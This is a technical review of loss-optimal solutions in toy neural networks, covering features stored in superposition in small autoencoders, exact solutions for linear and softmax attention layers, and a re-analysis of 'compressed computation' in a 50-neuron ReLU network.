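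If so, the loss depends on three numbers. They are the diagonal entry a, the bias b and the standard deviation σ of the interference relative to the signal. The loss per feature is

L = (1 − p) E[ReLU(aν + b)²] + p E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²]

Here u is the value of an active feature, uniform between 0 and 1, and ν is normal with standard deviation σ and mean 0, since the bias can cancel any average interference. The first term is the error on inactive features, and the second is the error on active ones.

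The network can choose a and b freely, but its width limits how small σ can be. For shared weights, this follows from Benedetto and Fickus's limit on squared overlaps. To extend the limit to separate matrices, scale M so that every diagonal entry is 1. Its trace is then n. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, at most m of which are nonzero, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squared magnitudes add up to at least n²/m. The squared entries of a matrix always add up to at least as much as its squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by n rows shows that the squared off-diagonal entries in a row add up to at least n/m − 1 on average. Each input has variance p/3 − p²/4, which gives

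σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

For instance, with eight features per dimension and p = 0.01, σ is at least 0.15, while an active feature averages 0.5.

Equality holds only if M is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. A tight frame with columns of equal length meets these conditions, so training the decoder separately cannot reduce the interference below the minimum possible with shared weights.

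### The Persian rug

Cowsik and colleagues also built a matrix that reaches this limit. They started from an n × n *Hadamard matrix*, a matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular, with n a power of two. They picked m rows at random, divided them by √m, and used the columns of the resulting m × n matrix as feature directions. Each column has length 1. Because the chosen rows are perpendicular and equally long, the nonzero eigenvalues of M all equal n/m. Plotted for 256 features and 40 dimensions, M has a fractal pattern that resembles a Persian rug.

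The smallest cases give familiar shapes. The four rows of a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The last three rows give the four corners of a tetrahedron. The second and third give two antipodal pairs. The first and second give only two directions, each shared by two features that the network cannot tell apart. This choice has the same σ as the two antipodal pairs but a higher loss, so σ alone does not determine the loss in small networks. In large networks with randomly chosen rows, the interference is a sum of many small terms of both signs, and the particular choice of rows matters much less.

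Cowsik and colleagues chose a and b numerically, then compared the artificial network with trained ones over a range of widths. The losses were essentially the same, even though the trained weights looked nothing like a rug. This suggests that the detailed pattern of the weights has little effect on the loss.

The limit on σ is a theorem, but the reduction to three numbers relies on patterns seen in trained networks and on a normal approximation, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the analysis heuristic. The result is an approximate minimum among networks that treat all features alike, and a network that treats identical features differently might reach a lower loss.

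The formula also predicts how the loss changes with width. In an extremely narrow network, interference is much larger than the signal, and the loss per feature is about p/3, the same as in a network that stores nothing. When m/n is much larger than p, the loss is of order p²n/m, up to a factor of log(1/p).

For small p and many features per dimension, the variance of the interference, σ², is about pn/3m. Inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so the bias must be about σ√(2 log(1/p)) below zero to remove nearly all the interference in their outputs. This bias also distorts active features by a similar amount. Squaring that distortion and multiplying by the probability p that a feature is active gives p²(n/m) log(1/p), up to a constant.

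For p = 0.001 and ten features per dimension, minimising the loss over a and b gives a loss of about 0.000012 per feature, compared with 0.0003 for the best linear network. Most of the remaining error comes from estimating the values of active features, not from identifying which features are active. Cowsik and colleagues prove that, with interference of this kind, no activation function applied to each output separately can reduce the loss below order p²n/m, because even the best possible estimate of u from u + ν has a squared error of order σ².

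### Proven bounds for power activations

One way to avoid the normal approximation is to change the activation function. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) replaces the ReLU with an odd power t^q, such as t³, so each output is (Wᵢ·Wx)^q. The encoder and decoder share weights, there is no bias, and feature values are symmetric around zero.

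The best network is judged by how much it lowers the total loss compared with a network that always outputs zero. If the columns of W are perpendicular, the reduction is at most of order pm, because each of the m dimensions stores one feature, which is active with probability p. The same bound holds for a linear network.

Superposition can do much better because raising small overlaps to the power q shrinks them. With q = 3, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001. The term (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)^q equals the dot product of two longer vectors with m^q coordinates, so the network resembles a linear decoder that reads from m^q dimensions. Each dimension can reduce the loss by at most order p, so the total reduction is at most order pm^q.

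To show that networks can reach this order, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner used finite fields to construct m^q directions in m dimensions, with all overlaps at most a constant times 1/√m. Random directions would be worse by only a logarithmic factor. For large m and more than m^q features, the best reduction G satisfies, up to constants,

min(pm^q, mp^(1/q)) ≤ G ≤ min(pm^q, m)

The upper limit of m requires an extra assumption, roughly that active values have a bell-shaped distribution with tails like a normal distribution's. The limit applies to any decoder, because the proof compares the network with the best possible estimate of the features from the hidden layer.

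When p is at most m^(−q), the two sides agree and G is of order pm^q, which is m^(q−1) times its value under perpendicular storage. For cubic activations and 100 dimensions, this factor is about 10,000, ignoring constants. But this requires p to be at most one in a million, so on average at most one of the million stored features is active at a time.

For less sparse features, there is a gap between the lower and upper bounds. At p = 0.0001 in the same example, perpendicular storage gives 0.01, the proven lower bound is about 4.6 and the upper bound is 100, again ignoring constants. Superposition is clearly better than perpendicular storage, but nobody knows by how much. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also optimised cubic networks numerically, with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions. The results followed the predicted line for very sparse features but did not settle what happens at higher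 p.

These are rigorous statements about the lowest possible loss, but they do not determine the constants or identify the best weights. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds anything as structured as their construction.

### From partial to full representation

In the range where the bounds disagree, the construction stores only some of the features. At p = 0.0001 it stores about 46,000 of more than a million, although all the features are identical. The networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions also dropped most of their features. A solution that treats all features alike cannot store some and drop others. Guo and colleagues worked out when a large ReLU autoencoder should store only some of its features.

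To count represented features, they use

r = (Σᵢ |Wᵢ|²)² / Σᵢ |Wᵢ|⁴

If 6,000 columns have the same length and 4,000 are zero, r is 6,000. The fraction r/n is the *order parameter*, the quantity physicists use to tell two phases apart. It is below 1 in the partial phase and 1 in the full phase.

Guo and colleagues use 10,000 features in their main experiments and between 1,000 and 65,536 in others. Every column has length 1 at the start of training, so training removed the features that end up with almost no weight in narrow networks. In wide networks, all columns kept nearly the same length. At the settings they repeated with ten random seeds, the loss and r/n barely varied, and training for longer changed nothing.

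The theory assumes that r features are represented with equal lengths and biases, and that the other n − r have no weight. It assigns the represented features the smallest average squared overlap that r directions can have, which is the limit in the Persian rug analysis with r in place of n. It treats interference as normally distributed, and numerical optimization then gives the best length, bias and r.

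A simpler formula holds when many features are active on each input but they are still a tiny fraction of the total. Let f = r/n. For features uniform between 0 and 1, the loss per feature is approximately

L = p [ f² × (pn/6m) ln(1/p) + (1 − f)/3 ]

The second part comes from dropped features. The first grows as f² because there are fn represented features, and each receives interference in proportion to how many others the network represents. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = m/m*, where

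m* = pn ln(1/p)

The best network represents every feature once its width reaches m*. Since pn is the average number of active features, the required width depends mainly on how many features are active at once and only logarithmically on how many exist. With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, m* is about 265. In the experiments, the networks were in the full phase by a width of 350.

The formula also shows why a network should treat identical features differently. At half the critical width, the loss is p/3 if the network represents every feature or none of them, but p/4 if it represents half. Each added feature increases the interference for all the others, so leaving some out can lower the loss even when a represented feature has a smaller error than a dropped one. At m*, a represented feature's error is half that of a dropped one.

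This seems to conflict with the results of Cowsik and colleagues, who saw the diagonal entries become more equal as n grew, at every setting they tried. However, the split should occur only when m/n is below about p ln(1/p), which is 0.027 in the example, so it would not appear in a study of wider networks. Their networks also had separate decoders. In both analyses, the loss well above m* falls roughly as 1/m and grows roughly as the square of the number of active features. Well below m*, the loss is close to p/3 and depends only weakly on width.

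The simple formula predicts that r/m stays constant throughout the partial phase, but in the trained networks r/m changed with width and peaked near the transition. The full numerical calculation matches the measured r and loss much better, though it still uses a normal approximation and finds the minimum only within an assumed two-group family.

Using networks whose columns they forced to have equal length, Guo and colleagues traced the small gap between predicted and trained losses in the full phase mainly to the approximation that interference is normally distributed. Training reduced the average squared overlap of these networks to its theoretical minimum. But in wider networks the interference had fewer large positive values than a normal distribution, so less of it passed through the ReLU. Antipodal pairs rely on the same asymmetry. The effect disappears as m/n approaches zero.

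The critical width also resembles a limit from compressed sensing, where recovering k active features out of n takes on the order of k log(n/k) random measurements. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a related result for the ReLU decoder. If features are either 0 or 1 and the columns form a nearly tight frame with small overlaps, a suitable bias lets the network identify exactly which features are active, with high probability, as long as the average number of active features is at most of order m/log n. Guaranteeing this for every possible set of active features requires much sparser inputs, with at most about √m active features even for the most regular frames. Because these theorems are about identifying features rather than minimising squared error, they support the estimate of m* but don't prove it.

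Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so Guo and colleagues also tried activation probabilities that fall off as a power of a feature's rank, pᵢ ∝ i^(−ε), while keeping the average number of active features fixed. For moderate ε, the network represented common features first and gave them a larger share of the dimensions. The loss fell, and the critical width increased because the rarest features were the last to be worth representing. When ε was well above 1, the column lengths varied continuously, without two separate groups or a clear transition.

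## Exact solutions for attention layers on simple tasks

The networks so far process each input by itself. Language models are *transformers*, which process a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and their *attention layers* carry information from one token to another. An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update a token, it scores every token by taking the dot product of the updated token's query with that token's key. *Softmax* turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The layer then adds the weighted average of the values to the token's vector. *Linear attention* leaves out the softmax and uses the scores as weights, which makes it much easier to analyze.

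### Regression from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input, without changing their weights. A simple version of this *in-context learning* is linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x. The inputs have d standard normal coordinates, and yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w is a standard normal vector redrawn for each prompt. The layer must predict w·x.

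If the new input supplies the query, the xᵢ serve as keys and the yᵢ as values, linear attention predicts

a × (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

and only the number a remains to be chosen. Let S be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction is then a·wᵀSx, and the error is wᵀ(aS − I)x, where I is the identity matrix. Averaging the squared error over w and x gives

L = a² E[tr S²] − 2a E[tr S] + d

The expected trace of S is d. The trace of S² is a sum over N² pairs of examples, divided by N². The N pairs of an example with itself each contribute E|xᵢ|⁴ = d(d + 2) on average, and each of the other N(N − 1) pairs contributes d. The loss is therefore

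L = d [ a²(N + d + 1)/N − 2a + 1 ]

It is lowest at a = N/(N + d + 1), where it equals d(d + 1)/(N + d + 1).

With 5 dimensions and 20 examples, the best a is about 0.77 and the loss is about 1.15. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 5, and a = 1 gives 1.5. The best layer shrinks its predictions because S varies around the identity from prompt to prompt.

This calculation assumed the form of the predictor. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that no other weights of a linear attention layer do better. They also solved the case where the inputs have a general covariance matrix. The number a then becomes a matrix with the same eigenvectors as the covariance, and along a direction with variance λⱼ its eigenvalue is

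aⱼ = N / ((N + 1)λⱼ + Σₖ λₖ)

With variances of 4 and 1 and 20 examples, the two values are 0.22 and 0.77. The loss is 0.64, compared with 1.01 for the best single number.

The prediction is the same as that of one step of gradient descent on the examples' squared error, starting from w = 0. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) prove that this also holds for noisy examples in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. Experiments in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that a trained linear layer matched this step almost perfectly. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to the global minimum from a suitable random start.

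All four premises of a loss-optimal explanation are proved here, but only for a simplified layer. Both analyses drop the softmax, merge the key and query matrices into one, merge the value and output matrices, and use the population loss. For a single layer, the proof shows that the best weights contain many zeros. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues had to impose zeros and symmetry on the weights to find the global minimum, and for deeper networks they identified only certain critical points.

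The optimum also depends heavily on the architecture. Twenty noiseless examples determine five unknowns exactly, so ordinary least squares would have a loss of zero. The loss of 1.15 comes entirely from restricting the predictor to one linear attention layer.

The solution predicts how the layer fails on unfamiliar data. If the layer is trained on long prompts with standard normal inputs and then receives inputs twice as large, S becomes about four times the identity, so the layer's predictions are about four times too large. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear attention is brittle in this way, even after training on inputs with many different covariances. Larger transformers with softmax were less brittle in their experiments, so this part of the explanation does not apply to them.

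*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies training tasks whose w always lies in one r-dimensional subspace. For long prompts without noise, the best layer projects onto that subspace. If the test tasks come from a subspace tilted by an angle θ, the layer discards the part of w outside the training subspace, and its loss is r sin²θ. Training on two perpendicular subspaces, with half the tasks from each, removes this loss for every subspace in between. This works because the training loss depends on w only through its covariance, so the layer has the same optimum as if the tasks had filled the whole 2r-dimensional space. GPT-2 models trained on such prompts showed the same pattern.

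### Softmax as the best possible weighting

Softmax attention does worse than linear attention on this regression task. *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* (Cui, Ren and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a softmax layer with a single *head* (one set of queries, keys and values). It assumes unlimited training prompts and many examples per prompt, sets several blocks of weights to zero and holds the scale v of the values fixed. Weighting normally distributed inputs by exp(xᵢ·x/v) shifts their mean to x/v, so the weighted average of the yᵢ is close to w·x/v, and multiplying by v gives approximately the right answer, w·x. For d = 5, the paper's formula gives a loss of about 96/N at the best v, in the units used above, compared with about 30/N for linear attention.

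Softmax weights are always positive, but an example that points away from x should get a negative weight. Subtracting a second head's output from the first's can supply negative weights, and two heads achieve a lower loss than one. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient flow from a special starting point brings a multi-head layer to within a constant factor of the lowest loss on several regression tasks at once.

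Softmax does much better when the layer has to find one token among many. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this task called *single-location regression*. Each input has T tokens with d coordinates each, and one token at a random position is relevant. The target is that token's component along a hidden direction v\*. A second hidden direction, k\*, helps locate the token. In the "spiked" version, the relevant token is shifted along k\* by √ν, where ν is the signal strength. In the "max" version, a token is more likely to be relevant if it has a large component along k\*. The layer learns two vectors, k for the scores and v for the values.

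The population loss depends on these 2d weights only through seven numbers, the *order parameters*: the four overlaps of k and v with k\* and v\*, the squared lengths of k and v, and the overlap between k and v. For large d and a random start, the overlaps of k with v\*, v with k\*, and k with v vanish. Gradient descent keeps these three at zero, so the other four are enough to track training.

The *Bayes risk* is the lowest loss that any predictor could have, even one that knew both hidden directions. The optimal predictor averages the tokens' components along v\*, weighting each token by the probability that it is the relevant one. In the spiked version, Bayes' rule makes this probability proportional to exp(√ν sₗ), where sₗ is the component of token l along k\*, so the normalized weights are exactly a softmax. A softmax layer with k = √ν k\* and v = v\* therefore reaches the Bayes risk,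 and the same argument works for the max version with ν in place of √ν. The remaining loss is 1 minus the average weight on the relevant token. Reaching the Bayes risk is a stronger result than most loss-optimal results, since no other architecture could do better.

Linear attention, which here gives a token with score s the weight 1 + s, does worse than softmax attention. With two tokens and ν = 10, its lowest loss in the spiked version is 0.14, while numerical integration gives about 0.02 for softmax. As the signal grows, the linear layer's loss falls only as 1/ν, while the softmax layer's falls exponentially. If the relevant token is always the one with the largest component along k\*, softmax can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The linear layer's loss is then 0.66 with 10 tokens and 0.93 with 100, compared with a loss of 1 from always predicting zero.

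Part of the gap comes from how fast the weights grow. An exponential lets one token outweigh many irrelevant ones, which a linear function cannot do. The rest comes from dividing the weights by their total. Suppose there is no signal and inputs have one, two or three tokens, equally often. The best weight is 1/T for each token. Softmax produces this automatically and has a loss of 0.39, but the linear layer must use one weight for all lengths and has a loss of 0.50. Duranthon and colleagues also tried a normalised weighting that grows more slowly than an exponential, and its loss fell between the two.

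Their layer has no learned query, because the task does not need one. The figures for linear attention are minima among weights whose three cross-overlaps are zero. They are proven only to be local minima in the full weight space. The predictions for finite training sets use the *replica method*, a standard but non-rigorous technique from physics, and they agreed closely with numerical optimization from random starts. Softmax no longer reached the best possible loss, but it had a lower loss than linear attention in every setting tested.

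### When more data changes the minimum

With finite data, the best weights can change as the training set grows. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied a task that a layer can approach by letting tokens attend to each other according to either their positions or their content. They call attention based on content *semantic*.

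Each input in the main example is a "sentence" of two tokens, each a random d-dimensional vector. The target output is a mixture of the tokens, with weights that come partly from a fixed table of positions and partly from a softmax that depends on how the tokens align with a hidden direction. A parameter ω sets the share of the positional part. The trained layer uses one weight vector for both queries and keys, and its value matrix is the identity. Its input is each token plus a fixed vector that encodes the token's position.

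The training loss has two important minima. At the positional minimum, the weight vector overlaps with the position vectors and not with the hidden direction, and at the semantic minimum the reverse is true. Cui and colleagues calculated the loss at both minima in the limit where the number of training sentences and d grow together at a fixed ratio. For a sizeable range of ω, the positional minimum is lower when there are few sentences relative to d, and the semantic minimum is lower when there are many. The switch requires more data when the positional share of the target is larger.

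As in the two-feature autoencoder, two minima coexist and their losses cross, but here the amount of data determines which is lower. Minimising the population loss, as most of the derivations so far do, would predict semantic attention, which is the wrong optimum for a small training set. When there is too little data for the switch, a plain linear layer that ignores content has a lower test error than the attention layer, so the positional solution is not a good way to use positions. The attention layer does better than the linear layer only once there is enough data for the semantic solution.

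The evidence that these are the lowest minima is incomplete. The equations may have other solutions, although the authors found none with a lower training loss, and the derivation assumes that a certain algorithm converges. Gradient descent in 1,000 dimensions matched the calculated losses and overlaps, but each run started near the minimum it was meant to reach. Starting near the semantic minimum requires already knowing the hidden direction. Runs from random weights could end in either minimum or get stuck in a third.

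### A minimum that ignores the last token

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, found a simpler task on which training repeatedly converges to a suboptimal solution. The input is a *Markov chain*, here a string of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A 0 changes to a 1 with probability α, and a 1 changes to a 0 with probability β. A one-layer transformer predicts the next symbol. Its loss is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next symbol.

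The best possible prediction uses only the last symbol, and the paper constructs weights that achieve it for every α and β. These weights turn attention off, which works because the layer adds the attention output to the token's own vector, and that vector already encodes the last symbol. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, training reached this solution, and attention contributed only about 1 per cent of the resulting vector.

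The outcome was different at α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, where a 1 follows a 0 half the time and another 1 only 20 per cent of the time. Overall, about 38 per cent of symbols are 1s. Predicting from the last symbol gives a loss of 0.619, while always giving 1 a probability of 38 per cent gives 0.666. The trained network often made the constant prediction, even with the best training settings found in a systematic search.

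The cause is *weight tying*, the common practice of using the same weights to represent input symbols and to produce the prediction. Makkuva and colleagues proved that with tied weights and α + β above 1, the constant prediction is a local minimum. In a rough calculation where e is the shared vector and the other weights are small, a 1 in the last position changes the network's score for another 1 by e·e, which is never negative. But when α + β exceeds 1, a 1 makes another 1 less likely, so any small e pushes the prediction the wrong way and raises the loss. The network can reverse the sign with its feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately after the attention step, but only if that layer's weights are large.

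With separate vectors e and a for input and output, the change is e·a, which can be negative, so the local minimum becomes a saddle point. In the experiments, the untied network always reached the global minimum. Tied networks with two or more layers also reached it, after a plateau at the loss of the constant prediction. The global minimum makes the same predictions in all these cases, so its loss can't be used to predict these differences in training. A follow-up, *Local to Global* (2024), studies how the starting weights determine which of the two minima training reaches.

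The theorems assume a binary alphabet, the population loss and a layer without the usual normalisation step. Experiments went worse on chains where each symbol depends on the one before last. The networks again made the constant prediction, even with untied weights or more layers. Limiting attention to the most recent symbols helped. A one-layer network learned the rule when it could attend to 40 symbols, but not when it could attend to 100. The task does not require the longer range, so training probably failed to find good weights.

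### Layers that cannot reach the optimum and layers that miss it

A trained network can fall short because its architecture cannot represent the optimal solution or because training does not find it. An experiment by Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, shows both failures. In their recall task, a trigger word appears somewhere in a sentence, followed by an answer word. The sentence ends with the trigger word again, and the model must predict the answer word. In a noisy version, the correct continuation is sometimes a generic word instead, just as "to" might precede "Bob" or "the".

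The constructed solution gives an attention score of λ to each token that comes directly after the trigger. The setup makes this possible by using perpendicular word vectors that do not change in training and by including the previous word in each token's vector. The answer's score, or *logit*, is then λ times the number of times the answer followed the trigger. As λ grows, the loss falls toward zero, or toward the unavoidable loss from the noise, but no finite weights reach that limit, so the loss has no minimiser.

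Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang trained 13 variants for 2,000 steps each. The "restricted" variants could adjust only the scales in the constructed solution, while the others could learn the weight matrices freely. The variants also differed in the type of attention and in whether the feed-forward layer received the attention output or only the last token. Four variants missed the optimum without noise and six missed it with noise. The explanations in the last column come partly from the paper and partly from checking what each formula can produce.

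| Variants that missed the optimum | Without noise | With noise | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, softmax (two variants) | Missed | Missed | Cannot express it |
| Restricted, linear or ReLU, last token only (two variants) | Reached | Missed | Cannot express it with noise if the generic word's logit is fixed |
| Free, softmax, last token only | Missed | Missed | Training did not find it |
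| Free, linear, last token only | Missed | Missed | Training did not find it |

In the restricted softmax layers, the attention weights add up to 1, so without noise the answer's logit cannot exceed 1. With a vocabulary of 60 words, this keeps the answer's probability below about 5 per cent, however long the layer is trained. The free softmax layer does not have this limit because its value matrix can multiply the output by any factor. The free linear layer can represent the same solution that the restricted linear layer found without noise. The two free layers therefore failed because training did not find a good solution, at least within 2,000 steps.

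The second row is less clear-cut. In those variants, the feed-forward layer gives the generic word a constant logit, while the answer's logit grows with λ. If the constant keeps its value from the paper's construction, the probabilities of the two words cannot stay in the right proportion as λ grows. If training can raise the constant along with λ, the model can reach the optimum whenever the answer follows the trigger exactly once, as it did in these experiments.

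The variants that reached the optimum did not all learn the same solution. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang tested the variants on answer words that had never been answers in training. Every fully restricted variant generalised to these words, including the two softmax layers with a poor loss. Every variant with free weights failed, including those with the lowest possible training loss, and so did one in which only the attention matrix was free. For a small case of that last kind, the paper proves that gradient descent moves the attention matrix in a different direction from the constructed one. The learned matrix gives a token a higher score if it follows the trigger, but also if it was an answer in training. The training loss does not penalise this because every answer in the training distribution gets that higher score.

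## What low loss shows about computation with shared neurons

Networks have to compute with features as well as store them. A layer performs *computation in superposition* when it uses overlapping sets of neurons to compute more functions than it has neurons. One small network reached a lower loss than it could have if each neuron served only one function. The low loss turned out to have a cause other than computation in superposition, although the network had seemed to have learned to compute this way.

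### A hundred functions, fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Each feature was active with probability 0.01, and active features took values between −1 and 1. The loss was squared error.

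The *naive solution* gives 50 features a neuron each and computes their functions exactly. It drops the other 50, outputting zero for them. When a dropped feature is active, its value x is negative half the time, and zero is then the correct output. The other half of the time, the squared error is x², which averages 1/3. The average loss per activation is therefore 1/6 for a dropped feature and 1/12, or 0.0833, across all 100 features. The squared-error losses below use this same per-activation average.

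The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06, and it did not favour any half of the features. When a single feature had the value 1, the neurons added about 0.6 to its output, where the naive solution would have added either 1 or 0. Several neurons contributed to each function, and each of those neurons also contributed to other functions. The decomposition method found a weight component for each of the 100 functions, and removing the components for inactive features usually changed the output little.

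Braun and colleagues concluded that the network performed more computations than it had neurons. They called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should. Their experiments did not settle whether it did.

### A second term in the target

The network first placed each feature along its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A *residual connection* then carried this vector past the neurons and added it to their output, and the network read each feature back along its original direction. Braun and colleagues meant the residual connection to supply x unchanged, so they set the target to x + ReLU(x), which should have left exactly ReLU(x) for the neurons to compute.

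Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but they still overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivered x plus a little of every other active feature, and the neurons could lower the loss by correcting this. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the whole set-up is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

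y = ReLU(x) + Mx

Here M = I − EᵀE, where each column of E is one feature's random direction. The entries of this *mixing matrix* are the overlaps between these directions, with their signs reversed. An explanation that mentions only the 100 ReLU functions describes a different loss from the one that training lowered, so it fails the first premise of a loss-optimal explanation.

Bhagat and colleagues trained the plain layer with M set to zero, and it no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. Mixing might still have helped training find a good way of computing the ReLUs that would also work on the clean target. To test this, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the naive level.

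They also trained networks with random mixing matrices whose entries had a standard deviation σ between 0 and 0.08. The loss fell as σ rose to about 0.03, then increased again. Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the naive solution there and did worse in smaller spaces. They did not know that this choice gave close to the most helpful amount of mixing.

Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars. This matters less for the result at M = 0, because one can also derive it without experiments.

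### Why the clean task leaves no room

Each output is a weighted sum of the same 50 neuron values, so the 100 outputs together always lie in a subspace of at most 50 dimensions. Any part of the target outside that subspace is error. Suppose that only feature i is active, with a positive value x. The clean target is then x times the i-th coordinate direction. Let dᵢ be the fraction of that direction's squared length that lies outside the subspace. For every 50-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space,

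Σᵢ dᵢ = 100 − 50 = 50

On average, then, at least half of each feature's squared target is lost, so the loss is at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 0.0833, which is exactly the naive loss. Inputs with several active features lower this bound by less than half a per cent at p = 0.01. Under squared error, no arrangement of 50 neurons can do noticeably better than the naive solution on the clean task, so a network with a loss of 0.06 must also be fitting something else.

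Mixing lowers this limit because it makes some subspaces better than others. When feature i is positive, the target is x times the i-th column of I + M, and these columns extend further in some directions than in others. The best subspace is spanned by the 50 eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a rough calculation gives a new limit of about 0.057, just below the loss of the trained network. Projecting the targets onto that subspace would give an active feature an average response of about 0.63, close to the 0.6 that Braun and colleagues measured.

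The trained weights are consistent with this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' read and write directions lie mostly in the subspace spanned by those top 50 eigenvectors. They also built weights from a factorisation of M, without training. These weights gave a lower loss than the naive loss over a range of σ, but they did not reach the trained network's loss and were less sparse, so the exact mechanism is still unknown.

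The naive solution was a reasonable baseline and is almost optimal for the clean task. But comparing losses is only informative if both networks have the same target. On the target with mixing, the naive weights would have a loss of about 0.116, because they leave out Mx.

### Changing the exponent

The limit of 0.0833 depends on squaring the errors. To see why, take two features that share one neuron. The neuron adds up its two inputs, and half of its value goes to each output. If one feature is active with a positive value x, both outputs equal x/2, so each is wrong by x/2. The alternative is to give the neuron to one feature and drop the other, which produces an error of x half the time and no error otherwise. If the loss raises errors to the power q, the ratio of the two losses is

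2(x/2)^q / (x^q/2) = 2^(2−q)

At q = 2 the ratio is 1, so sharing and dropping have equal loss. Sharing has the lower loss when q is above 2, and at q = 4 its loss is a quarter of the loss from dropping. When q is below 2, dropping has the lower loss.

In a 2026 post on squared error in toy models, Linda and Phil found the same tie for networks that only store features and read them out linearly. With one active feature at a time, dropping features, pairing them, and arranging them in a triangle or tetrahedron all gave the same squared error. They suspected but did not prove that this holds for any arrangement that uses all the dimensions. The subspace argument proves it, because with the best linear readout the error depends only on the number of dimensions. The toy autoencoder avoids the tie because it applies a ReLU after its readout.

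Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tested the effect of the loss exponent on the ReLU task. They removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x), set p to 0.02, and trained networks with several exponents, using ten random seeds. Heimersheim was also an author of both earlier studies.

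The standard deviation of the features' errors, divided by their mean, measures how unevenly a network's error is spread across its features. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, as in the naive solution, and 0 if all features have the same error. With squared error, the ratio was 0.999. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 across seeds.

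So the switch occurs somewhere between 2 and 2.5, as expected from the two-feature calculation. The calculation does not explain why training with squared error ended at the naive solution, since sharing would have done about as well. The cause must be small effects that the calculation leaves out, such as inputs with several active features, or the path of training itself.

The networks trained with higher exponents also show that comparing squared errors can be misleading. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot each feature's squared error over inputs where that feature is positive, and by this measure the networks do far better than the naive solution. The plot leaves out interference in the outputs of inactive features. If one counts every output, the subspace limit still applies, and at p = 0.02 it is less than 1 per cent below the naive loss. Comparing total squared errors, as in the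 original experiment, would therefore show practically no advantage for these networks, even though they do share their neurons.

### The code that training found

Under the fourth-power loss, the naive solution's loss is 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a small constant offset to the outputs of the dropped features reduces this only to 26 times. Since the target is now clean and all 100 features have low error, some neurons must be used for several features. The loss does not show how, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim examined the weights.

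The input weights are either large, around 0.34, or small and negative, around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between 5 and 7 of the 50 neurons, which form its *codeword*. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a single positive feature is active, the neurons in its codeword switch on and the ReLU keeps the others at zero. The output weights are close to a scaled *pseudoinverse* of the input weights, the usual substitute for an inverse when a matrix is not square.

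Codewords that share neurons cause interference. The network reduces this interference by making all its outputs too small, so a single active feature comes out at about 81 per cent of its true value. The fourth-power loss is lower for many small errors than for a few large ones, because an error of 0.1 adds only a ten-thousandth as much loss as an error of 1.

To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, the researchers took the neuron values that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons in another feature's codeword. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was then the largest. So which neurons are active matters much more than their exact values.

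They also rebuilt the network from a simplified description consisting of the list of codewords and three numbers: the large input weight, the small input weight and the scale of the pseudoinverse. The table compares the rebuilt network and several others with the trained one.

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 56 |
| Naive solution | 28 |
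| Naive solution with an offset | 26 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Designed codewords of 5 neurons with small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Trained input weights, pseudoinverse as output weights | 1.15 |

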